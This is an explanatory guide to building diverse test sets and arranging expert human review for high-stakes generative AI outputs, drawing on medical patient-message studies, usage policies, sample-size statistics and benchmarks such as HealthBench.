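# Diverse test sets and expert human review for high-stakes generative AI outputs

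## What counts as high-stakes, and what the two safeguards do

Generative AI systems draft replies to patients, letters to tenants, summaries of benefit claims and answers to people in crisis. Organisations that use them this way are commonly advised to adopt two safeguards. Before release, staff should run the system on a varied set of test cases, chosen to cover its users, languages and uses, and score the answers. Once the system is live, people qualified in the field should read its sensitive outputs. Most of the measured evidence about either safeguard comes from medicine, and much of it from a single task, answering the messages that patients send to their doctors through a hospital's website or app.

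*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a system used at a large Dutch academic hospital in 2024. The records software sorted each incoming message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork). It then combined instructions for that category with the message and details from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and current medicines. OpenAI's GPT-4 used this combined text to draft a reply for the clinician.

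Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated the next step in a study summarised by PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one of the four concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The draft offered generic advice about stomach viruses. Every sentence in such a reply can be true, but it omits the instruction to get the child to a hospital.

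Before release, a hospital could have tested the system on a few dozen messages in which parents describe this emergency in their own words, and counted the drafts that told them to seek urgent care. The physician reviewing the draft could also have recognised the signs and rewritten the reply, though only five of the 20 physicians flagged the omission. Both safeguards could have caught another draft, which missed signs of a possible blood clot, in much the same way. Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination would probably recur in every reply about it, so a handful of test cases would expose the error if somebody had kept the answer key current. The last error, a typo in a medicine's name, might turn up once in thousands of drafts, so testers would probably never see it, and only a person reading that particular draft has a chance of catching it.

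### The basic terms

A *high-stakes output* is generated text that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, money, rights or access to services if it is wrong. The classification depends on the consequences of an error rather than the topic. An appointment reminder is high-stakes if a wrong date could make a claimant lose her benefits, but an explanation of heart disease for a school project usually isn't.

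A *test set* is a fixed collection of prompts or conversations and a method for scoring the answers, which an organisation uses to measure a system before or after release. It has to stay fixed so that a change in the score reflects a change in the system and not easier questions. A *slice* is the part of the test set that belongs to one group, language or use, scored separately. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 test messages well, and 30 of its 50 failures are among the 40 messages in Turkish. The overall score is 95%, but the organisation has to score the Turkish slice separately to see that it is only 25% for Turkish speakers.

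A *rubric* is the written criteria by which a reviewer or a model scores an answer. For the sick child, the criteria might be that the reply tells the parent to seek emergency care now and does not suggest waiting. An *expert reviewer* is a person qualified in the relevant field, here medicine, tenancy law or benefits, who grades test answers or checks live outputs. An engineer does not qualify just by understanding the model thoroughly.

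### Two jobs under one name

"Human review" can mean grading test answers or checking live outputs, and organisations that confuse the two tend to believe they have a protection they lack.

Grading AI outputs measures how often they could cause harm. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu and colleagues built a benchmark (a published test set) from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks across 10 specialties, with 12,747 expert annotations (*No-Harm-Jury*, 2026). The team tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on it and found advice that could cause severe harm in as many as 24.6% of the cases. Errors of omission, like the one in the child's case, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The team also scored a "do nothing" option to compare the harm in a recommendation with the harm of inaction.

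Figures like these depend on both the system and the test set. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 patient questions to an older generation of chatbots and found that 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe. The gap between 13% and 24.6% may reflect differences in the models, the difficulty of the cases or the definition of harm. A buyer can learn very little from a vendor's error rate unless the vendor also describes the test cases.

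Experts check live outputs to prevent harm. A busy physician reviewing a drafted reply has the patient's chart but usually no rubric or model answer, and she produces a corrected message rather than a score. In *pre-release review*, she reads the draft before it is sent. In a *sampled audit*, a colleague reads a sample of replies after patients have received them. An audit can prevent similar errors in the future, but it can't stop the original error from reaching a patient.

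A company that reports physicians' grades for a thousand answers has shown how its system did on those answers, but not that anyone will check the next one before it reaches a patient. It is also a mistake to treat approvals from case-by-case review as a quality score. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes two harms from a draft that departs from what a clinician would write: the clinician loses time editing it heavily, or sends it unedited and the patient receives the fault. A low edit rate can therefore mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read poor drafts closely.

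In a small study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians graded replies to 51 messages and preferred drafts from two models that their institution managed over those from Epic, which supplies the records software. The ratings varied, however, and the clinicians had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations. Although the grading showed which system to prefer, the study concluded that a person must still review each reply before it goes out.

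### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

Organisations often first encounter a definition of "high-stakes" in the conditions of use set by companies that sell access to language models. OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their conditions in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed the areas without defining them further. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, replaced "decisions" with "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects someone's safety, rights, access to essential services or comparable interests. The change matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write. An agent that files a tenant's court form has arguably not made a decision, but it has made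 a submission with legal effect. OpenAI also introduced the list of areas with "such as", so an unlisted area may still count as sensitive.

A separate OpenAI rule covers advice that requires a licence. In 2025 the company barred the "provision" of such advice, when tailored to a person, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The 2026 wording is aimed at those who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, and it forbids suggesting that the AI itself holds credentials.

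Anthropic's rules are more specific about the reviewer. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced clearer requirements, which took effect on November 12. The current *Usage Policy* no longer limits these requirements to consumer-facing outputs and applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation about an individual in one of 11 areas, which the table compares with OpenAI's list.

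| Area | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Listed | Advice on a person's rights or a specific matter; documents to sign or file |
| Medical | Listed | Diagnosis, treatment, dose, reading symptoms or test results, mental health conditions |
| Healthcare access | Not listed separately | Waiting-list priority, eligibility for care |
| Finance | Listed, together with credit | Personal investment recommendations, a person's own taxes |
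| Credit | Listed, together with finance | Loan decisions and limits, credit scores |
| Insurance | Listed | Underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage |
| Housing | Listed | Rental and purchase applications, eviction, foreclosure |
| Employment | Listed | Screening, hiring, pay, shifts, evaluation, dismissal |
| Education | Listed | Admissions, decisive exams, professional licences, misconduct findings |
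| Public services | "Essential government services" | Eligibility for benefits and their amount |
| Migration and adjudication | Migration listed | Immigration status; outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitral matters |
| Law enforcement | Listed with national security and intelligence; OpenAI must also approve the use | Prohibited: Claude may not make or suggest such decisions |
| Critical infrastructure, product safety components | Listed | Not among the 11; separate controls for equipment that Claude operates |

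In these 11 areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before an individual receives it as advice or anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change what the model wrote. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result. The individual must also be told that AI was involved. An earlier clause, which the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces, called for review by a qualified professional but did not mention authority to make changes. Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", although much depends on how it is interpreted. OpenAI asks only for "human review" of high-stakes actions and does not specify the reviewer's qualifications.

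Anthropic exempts general information, explanations of a decision that a qualified person has already given, and internal drafts that are not the final recommendation. Where the law permits, it also waives prior review for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for partial approvals. This is presumably because a wrong refusal hurts the individual more than a wrong approval, although a claimant who receives a benefit in error may later have to repay it.

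An organisation should probably define high-stakes uses more broadly than either company does. A general leaflet that misstates the deadline for contesting an eviction falls under Anthropic's exemption for general information, but a reader who relied on it could lose her home. The companies also change their definitions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, noted that journalism has dropped off Anthropic's high-risk list. The companies also have their own interests to protect, and the law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read the 2025 revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Legal duties apply separately. California, for example, requires a disclaimer on AI-generated clinical messages to patients unless a licensed professional has read and approved them.

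Neither company's usage policy requires customers to run a test set before using a model for high-stakes text, so an organisation can comply with both policies without knowing how often its system is wrong.

### Why the safeguards come as a pair

Suppose one message in 500 concerns a child with undiagnosed diabetes, and the system mishandles nearly all of them. A physician who reads 20 drafts a day sees one about every 25 working days. If she notices the fault, she fixes it and most likely thinks no more about it, and her colleagues do the same. A test set that deliberately includes 40 such messages would expose the pattern in an afternoon, while a random sample of 500 messages would contain only one on average. *First, do NOHARM*, by Wu and colleagues, makes the general point that experts who examine samples of outputs can judge the harm in those cases, but cannot systematically detect rare,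 severe failures or identify the kinds of task that produce them. Reviewers can also miss omissions, because a fluent draft leaves them nothing on the page to correct, so it helps to have a rubric that lists what the draft should include.

A test set gives no information about cases it does not contain. A reviewer with the chart open can deal with a new message that mentions a medicine released last month or switches languages halfway through. Adding more cases to the test set will not fix every problem. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites recent studies in which systems did much worse in deployment than in evaluation, and attributes the difference to unstated assumptions. One is that a good score on a proxy measure means a good outcome for the patient. No benchmark, however well designed, can settle whether that is true. For example, a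 draft that earns full marks for urging emergency care may still fail if the parent cannot follow the wording.

The two safeguards work best when each informs the other. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that organisations use what they learn from monitoring after release to update their evaluation priorities. In practice, when a physician rewrites the reply about the stomach virus, somebody removes the personal details from the message, adds it to the test set and writes a few variants, so that the correction helps more than one family. However, clinicians who both write the test cases and review the drafts will bring the same blind spots to each task, which limits how well one safeguard can catch what the other misses.

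### Cost, coverage and consistency

Every design has to balance three quantities. One is *cost*, which is mainly the time of qualified people, and review takes more of it than buyers tend to expect. A Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save, as Shryock reported in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found a near-universal need for edits in live pilots and no reliable time savings.

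*Coverage* is the range of users, languages and uses in the test set and, once the system is live, the share of outputs that someone reads. Reading everything soon becomes impossible, so *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends automated screening for most outputs and human review for those the screening flags. *Consistency* is how often two reviewers, or one reviewer on different days, reach the same verdict on the same answer. Ratings of the radiation oncology replies varied, which is a typical sign that consistency is lower than a single average score suggests.

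An organisation with 40 hours of expert time can do 480 gradings at five minutes an answer. With one grader per answer, that covers 60 cases in each of eight slices, but the organisation can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed. Using two graders per answer would show where they disagree, but would reduce coverage to 30 cases per slice. Each hour the experts spend on live drafts means 12 fewer gradings.

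## Deciding what the test set must cover and how many cases it needs

Testing 60 cases in each of eight slices makes sense only if the eight slices are the right ones and 60 cases are enough to reveal a problem in any of them. People who know the service can choose the slices, but the number of cases has to be calculated and is usually larger than they hoped.

### Building the coverage grid

Take a city housing office that wants a language model to draft replies to tenants. Its staff should start with four lists:

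- the uses, here repairs, rent arrears, evictions, benefit claims, applications and complaints
- the groups of users who might get worse answers, such as older tenants or tenants with disabilities
- the languages in which tenants write
- the kinds of failure, such as a wrong deadline, a missing warning, an invented rule or a needless refusal to help

Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also puts defining objectives before running tests and analysing results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

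Six uses, five groups and ten languages make a grid of 300 cells. One cell, for example, covers disabled tenants who write in Somali about an eviction. The kinds of failure don't need their own cells, because a reviewer can check each answer for all of them. But the cases have to give each kind of failure a chance to occur, since a test can't show that answers leave out deadlines if no tenant in it faces one.

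The office then marks the cells with the heaviest use, which it can estimate from message logs or call records, and the cells where an error would do the most harm. To judge harm, staff can ask what a tenant would do after reading a wrong answer and whether anyone could undo it. The office also marks cells for languages that few of the staff read, because nobody is likely to notice errors in those languages later.

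Finally, the office decides which cells or groups of cells will get their own reported score, though most of the 300 cells won't. It writes this decision down before it sees any results.

A grid like this gives the test set a much larger share of dangerous cases than the live service receives, so the plain average is a poor estimate of live performance. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes the score on one fixed set of questions from the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. The housing office wants the second score, so it has to weight each slice by its share of real traffic. Suppose the system answers 98% of routine messages and 70% of eviction messages acceptably. The average on a test set with equal numbers of each is 84%, but if evictions make up 3% of real messages, the expected live score is about 97%. The results should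 include both the expected live score and the 70% score on eviction messages.

### Why a general benchmark may not fit

A public benchmark may measure the wrong thing, though using one saves the work of building a grid. *A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance* (Sagae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set built for one narrow task, writing product descriptions for an online shop. The stakes are low, but the method also applies to high-stakes uses. The team listed 13 identity groups, six adjectives and 16 product categories, and crossed the lists two at a time to make 382 search queries. Crossing all three at once would have made 1,248. Seventy queries found no products, and the rest produced 7,047 rows. Slices ranged from 46 rows for lingerie to 669 for products found with the word "Chinese". A team that fills its grid with whatever it finds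 should expect similarly uneven coverage.

The team then had a model write the descriptions and scored them with a general-purpose toxicity classifier. Sexual wellness products scored about 21 times as high as appliances, largely because describing them accurately requires words that the classifier learned to flag. A housing office that scored replies about domestic violence this way could easily mistake its most careful answers for its worst. General leaderboards were also a poor guide to which model to buy. A small version of Meta's Llama came much closer to a larger one on product text than on the leaderboards.

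The dataset has a weakness of its own. The shop's search engine decided which products belonged to which group, and nobody verified those labels.

### What existing safety datasets cover

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open datasets on language model safety that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. English was the only language in 113 of them (78.5%). About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural conversations between people and models. Twenty-one of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023 consisted entirely of model-generated prompts, most often from a variant of GPT-3.5. More than half of the 2024 datasets reused older data in whole or in part, so an organisation that combines several of them may test the same prompts twice.

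The review also found growing interest in "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe answers. These resemble the prompts of a determined attacker, but not those of a vulnerable person who means no harm and believes what she reads. The vulnerable person probably matters more for high-stakes text.

Coverage beyond English has improved since then, though not evenly. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) examined 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and ten test general abilities. Only seven of the 27 focus on languages with scarce data or few evaluation tools. Eighteen don't account for dialect or for people who mix languages, only five systematically measure needless refusals, and only one reports validation in live production. These counts are approximate, since a second scorer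 who rated 12 of the 37 benchmarks gave the same score only 51% of the time.

Some of the gaps between languages in their review are large. A safety filter called WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but only 2.32% on Tamil, which people use on the same platforms. F1 combines the share of the filter's alarms that are correct with the share of harmful text it catches. The housing office can use public datasets to identify kinds of failure to test for, but it will have to write or collect most of its cases itself.

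### Where to get the cases

No source of cases is good at everything, so most test sets need several.

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real messages | Highest | Serious: staff must remove personal details and may need consent | Cheap to collect, slow to clean | Misses people who gave up on the service or never tried it |
| Frontline staff and users | High | Manageable if they change the details | Moderate | Memorable cases crowd out routine ones |
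| Experts | Sound on substance, often too tidy | Low risk | Highest per case | Textbook versions of a problem |
| Model-generated prompts | Variable | Low risk, unless the model works from real records | Lowest | Fluent, complete messages with little confusion in them |
| Adversarial testers | Good for attackers, poor for ordinary users | Low risk | High if the testers are skilled | Tricks that few real users would try |

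Logs are a good source of test cases for the heavily used cells, but they are nearly useless for a new service or a rare emergency, where experts and frontline staff have to supply the cases. Models are best used to generate variants of cases that people have already written. Adversarial cases should form a separate subset, because a score that combines them with ordinary messages doesn't measure performance on either group.

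Some problems appear only when real people use the system. NIST's ARIA programme therefore combines ordinary model testing with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and field tests, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Mark Przybocki of NIST told the outlet that red-teaming and field tests can reveal previously unknown effects.

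### How many cases a slice needs

Suppose the office wants to know whether Turkish speakers get worse answers than English speakers. It would worry if 90% of English answers were acceptable but only 85% of Turkish ones. Two conventions fix the size of the test. The *significance level*, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. *Power*, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For two separate groups of cases, the number needed in each is roughly

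n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.90 and 0.85, n is about 680. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, does the same calculation.

To make that comparison between any two of the 300 cells, the office would need about 204,000 cases, more than any housing office will grade. The office can reduce that number in two ways.

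The office can use fewer cases if it looks for bigger gaps. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 cases per slice, and telling 90% from 70% takes about 60. With the planned 60 cases in each of eight slices, the office can therefore find a slice that is failing badly, but not one somewhat worse than the others. Comparing a slice with a fixed standard of 90%, rather than with another slice, also roughly halves the number needed, to about 320 for a five-point drop.

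The office can save more by reporting results for each language, each group and each use instead of for each cell of the grid, because every case counts towards all three. With 680 cases in each of ten languages, spread evenly, the office has 6,800 cases, with 1,360 for each group and about 1,130 for each use. It can then compare any two languages, groups or uses with a thirtieth of the cases it would need to put 680 in every cell. Results for specific combinations are less precise, because each of the 300 cells holds only about 23 cases.

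Comparing two systems takes fewer cases than comparing two groups of users, because both systems can answer the same questions, which largely cancels out differences in question difficulty. Even so, Miller calculated in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions under plausible assumptions.

Often the office just wants to know how far to trust one score. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of cases. A score of 85% on 100 cases has a margin of about seven points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

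This formula is unreliable for small slices. If 27 of 30 answers are acceptable, it gives a range of 79% to an impossible 101%. The Wilson interval, which can't exceed 100%, gives 74% to 97%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many such methods on small evaluations and recommended Wilson for pass-or-fail scores with fewer than 100 cases. The same simulations are evidence against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed scores, because its intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 cases, a cutoff that is partly a judgement call but sensible to copy.

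### Rare harms

For the worst failures, even a 99% pass rate may be far too low. The expected number of failures is the number of messages multiplied by the failure rate (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). If an office sends 50,000 replies a year and 1% contain a dangerous error, it sends 500 dangerous replies a year.

A test with no failures only puts a probable upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical data. Zero failures in 300 cases means only that the rate is probably below 1%. Ruling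 out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The grid helps because the bound applies to whichever kind of message the office tested. Suppose one message in 500 concerns an eviction hearing within the next week. If the system handles 300 such messages without a dangerous error, its failure rate on urgent evictions is probably below 1%, so this failure affects fewer than one in 50,000 messages overall. Getting the same assurance from a random sample of all messages would take about 150,000 cases without such an error. This works only if the 300 cases resemble real urgent messages and the office thought to test urgent evictions in the first place.

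Kaur makes a related point about testing methods. Suppose an attack draws a harmful answer from an unsafe system nine times in ten, but from a safe one only one time in ten. A single attempt that produces no harmful answer then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would when the harm rate is one in 1,000. These rates are illustrative rather than measured, but they show why a skilled tester who knows where to look can be more useful than a larger test set. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems gives the office no evidence of whether a system is safe.

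Failures seem to cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found this pattern when running models on test questions built from templates, although some combinations of model and template produced no failures in 100,000 runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a smaller test set. It estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, measures how quickly the highest of those probabilities rises as the set grows, and uses 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of prompts, so they are better for deciding what to test next than for declaring a system safe.

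### Repeated runs and related cases

A language model can answer the same message differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single run matched the majority verdict on about 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised agreement to 95%. For high-stakes text, the office should record the share of bad answers for each case instead of the majority verdict. A reply that omits the hearing date one time in five would pass by majority, even though one tenant in five would miss her hearing.

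Running 100 cases ten times produces 1,000 answers but still tests only 100 cases. Repeats reduce the noise from variation in the model's answers, but they don't show how it would handle messages the office hasn't tried. In a worked example by Miller, running every question a second time cuts the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty) by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. So if a person has to grade every answer, adding a new case is usually more useful than repeating an old one. As a compromise, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes to stop repeating the cases on which the model behaves consistently and to use the remaining runs on the unstable ones.

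Cases that share a source provide less information than the same number of independent cases. If the office writes 60 scenarios and makes five versions of each, it has 300 prompts, but a system that misunderstands a scenario will probably fail several versions of it. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of versions and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five versions and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

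The correction can be large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave, so the test was only as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the true error was nearly twice the simple estimate. An office that translates one set of cases into all its languages should base the margin of error for its overall score on the number of original cases, not the number of translations.

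### False alarms from many slices

Every comparison at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm. Across 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is 64%. If the office compared each of its 300 cells with a standard that all of them met, about 15 would still look deficient.

*evalci* includes two standard corrections. Holm's method sorts the results from strongest to weakest and requires much stronger evidence for the first few, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. With either method, the correction has to cover every comparison the office made, including the ones it left out of the report. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) sets a good example by applying Benjamini–Hochberg to a set of primary tests and labelling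 everything else exploratory.

Strict correction for multiple comparisons makes real problems easier to miss, which is usually a worse mistake in a safety test than a false alarm. A missed problem can lead to someone losing her home, while a false alarm means the office has to test another batch of cases. It is probably best to use a lenient correction, or none, to shortlist suspicious slices, and then to test those slices on fresh cases. The worst of 300 scores is likely to be partly bad luck, so it would probably improve on a retest even if nobody fixed anything.

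### Pooling small slices

Splitting even a large dataset by a few characteristics can leave very few people in some groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) started with 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 of the women were over 80, and six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

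The usual responses are to drop the small groups or lump them together as "other", but both hide any problems in those groups. *Pooling* instead combines a slice's own score with information from the rest of the test set, giving the rest more weight when the slice is small. Herlihy and colleagues fitted a regression in which each group's estimate also uses data from groups that share a trait with it, such as age. It was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately. Statisticians use similar methods for subgroups in clinical trials, where people tend to read too much into extreme results, according to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026).

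In a simple version of pooling, suppose the overall score is 90% and true slice scores typically differ from it by about five points. If a slice with ten cases scores 60%, pooling gives that score a weight of about 22% and the overall score the other 78%, so the estimate for the slice is about 83%. With 100 cases and the same 60% score, the slice score's weight rises to about 74% and the estimate falls to 68%.

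Pooling biases the estimates. The most extreme version gives every group the same pooled score, and *SureMap* (2024) notes that this estimate is wrong unless the groups really are alike, though it can still do well when there are few cases. This bias is a serious drawback for safety work. If the system fails most Tamil speakers and the office has only ten Tamil cases, pooling will pull a very bad score towards a respectable one. The office should publish the raw count beside the pooled estimate and never use pooling to pass a slice that looks bad.

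Model-generated data can also fill small slices. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that synthetic records gave more accurate scores for small subgroups than the real test data alone. However, it tested this on census tables, and a convincing table row is much easier to generate than a convincing message from a frightened tenant.

### Many thin slices or a few well-measured ones

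A small group of test cases is useful for finding problems but gives a poor estimate of how often they occur. If a system fails half the time on one type of case, a group of seven such cases will almost certainly include at least one failure. If it fails one time in ten, all seven will pass about half the time.

A slice should get its own reported score only if a bad result would change what the organisation does and the organisation can produce enough cases to detect the smallest drop that would prompt that change. Otherwise, the slice should be merged with others that would probably fail for the same reason, with a few cases for each. One severe failure in any of these slices is enough reason to write more cases for it. The exception is a slice where a single wrong answer could do grave harm, which should have about 300 cases of its own, however rarely it comes up.

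With 3,000 cases, the housing office might spread 2,000 evenly over the grid. That puts six or seven in each cell and 200 in each language, and 200 is enough to tell a score of 90% from one of 80%. Another 900 would go to the three most dangerous kinds of message, 300 each. The last 100 should stay unwritten until the first results show where they are needed.

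## Writing test cases with frontline users and experts

The housing office has a plan for 3,000 test cases and now needs people to write them. Tenants and front-desk advisers know how tenants word their questions but may not know the right answers, while a housing lawyer who knows the answers may never have read a message from someone who has just found an eviction notice. Two large medical projects divided this work differently. In Rwanda, frontline health workers asked the questions and clinicians answered them. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, a language model produced most of the conversations and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring replies.

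### The Rwandan questions

Community health workers provide frontline care in Rwanda with fairly narrow training. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could answer these workers' questions about their patients. The head of the national programme recommended workers in four districts, and 101 took part. Each attended a one-day workshop on SBAR, a format for describing a case by its situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Over the next three weeks, they recorded 7,143 spoken questions in Kinyarwanda on smartphones the project supplied.

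Six nurses listened to the recordings. They rejected 1,534 questions (21%) that ignored the format, lacked details a clinician would need or were inaudible, and sorted the other 5,609 into 18 topics. Eight linguists corrected the machine-generated transcripts and English translations, while two supervisors rechecked a random tenth of each linguist's work. Twenty clinicians then answered 5,422 of the questions. They had to summarise each question before answering it, which is a quick way to catch misunderstandings. Finally, six senior doctors graded six answers to each of 524 randomly chosen questions, one from a clinician and five from language models, on 11 five-point scales.

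| Step | Who did it | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 101 community health workers | None, apart from travel costs and the phone |
| Screening and sorting | 6 nurses | $0.48 |
| Correcting transcripts and translations | 8 linguists | $1.13 |
| Answering | 6 senior nurses, 14 general practitioners | $3.80 (nurses), $5.43 (GPs) |
| Grading | 6 senior doctors | $9.17 |

Screening and language work cost about $1.74 in total per usable question, including screening the rejected ones. An answer cost two to three times as much, and grading more than five times as much. Most of the money in a project like this therefore goes on expert judgement rather than collecting questions. The figures leave out software, training and management, and are low partly because the authors worked unpaid. A housing office that asks tenants to write cases should expect to pay them.

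The question writers mostly asked about the problems they saw most often. Malaria accounted for 1,133 questions and maternal and newborn health for 802, but only 72 concerned gender-based violence and 56 concerned epidemics. The random sample for grading would have contained about five questions on epidemics, far too few to measure performance on that topic. The largest category was "other", with 1,613 questions, so the official list of topics evidently fits their work poorly.

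Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 4.49 and 4.48 out of 5. All five models beat the local clinicians, and Gemini-2 beat the GPs by an average of 0.83 points. Meditron, a medical model, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda, and the other four scored 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. Newer models have replaced all five, but the clinicians' results still matter for building test sets. The clinicians' answers were short, and the GPs averaged only 3.38 for including the important information. If the project had used these answers as the key, it would have penalised models for mentioning things the clinicians had left out.

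### How OpenAI built HealthBench

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A language model generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians had drawn up, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and self-consistency before physicians wrote the criteria, as *Medmarks* (2026) describes. Other conversations came from people trying to make models fail.

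Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria (*ClinConsensus* (2026)). Criteria that describe something a reply should do carry positive points, and those that describe mistakes carry negative points. A model judge decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total. Suppose the rubric for the child with diabetic ketoacidosis gives 10 points for sending the child to hospital now and 5 for naming the warning signs, and subtracts 8 for advising the parent to wait. A reply that only sends the child to hospital scores 10/15, or 67%. One that names the signs but advises waiting scores (5 − 8)/15, or −20%. The dangerous advice sharply lowers the score for that conversation, but a good average over 5,000 conversations can still hide it.

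OpenAI had several physicians check 34 shared criteria on critical behaviour, such as referring emergencies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged the same reply against the same criterion, and found that they disagreed in 22.5%. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but test writers can add it fairly easily, or leave details out on purpose and write a criterion that rewards asking for them.

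The criteria written for single conversations have more obvious faults. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), Japanese physicians adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and repeatedly found errors that were already in the original. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling a user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. In a conversation about an antidepressant, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting a skipped or split dose, and another deducted 10 for recommending it without consulting the psychiatrist. Hisada and colleagues attribute such contradictions to merging several physicians' rubrics without reconciling them. Another criterion ended mid-sentence. Reviewers flagged 67 of about 1,000 criteria, and roughly a third of those problems came from the original. These inherited errors affected only about 2% of the criteria, but some of those criteria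 carried close to the maximum points.

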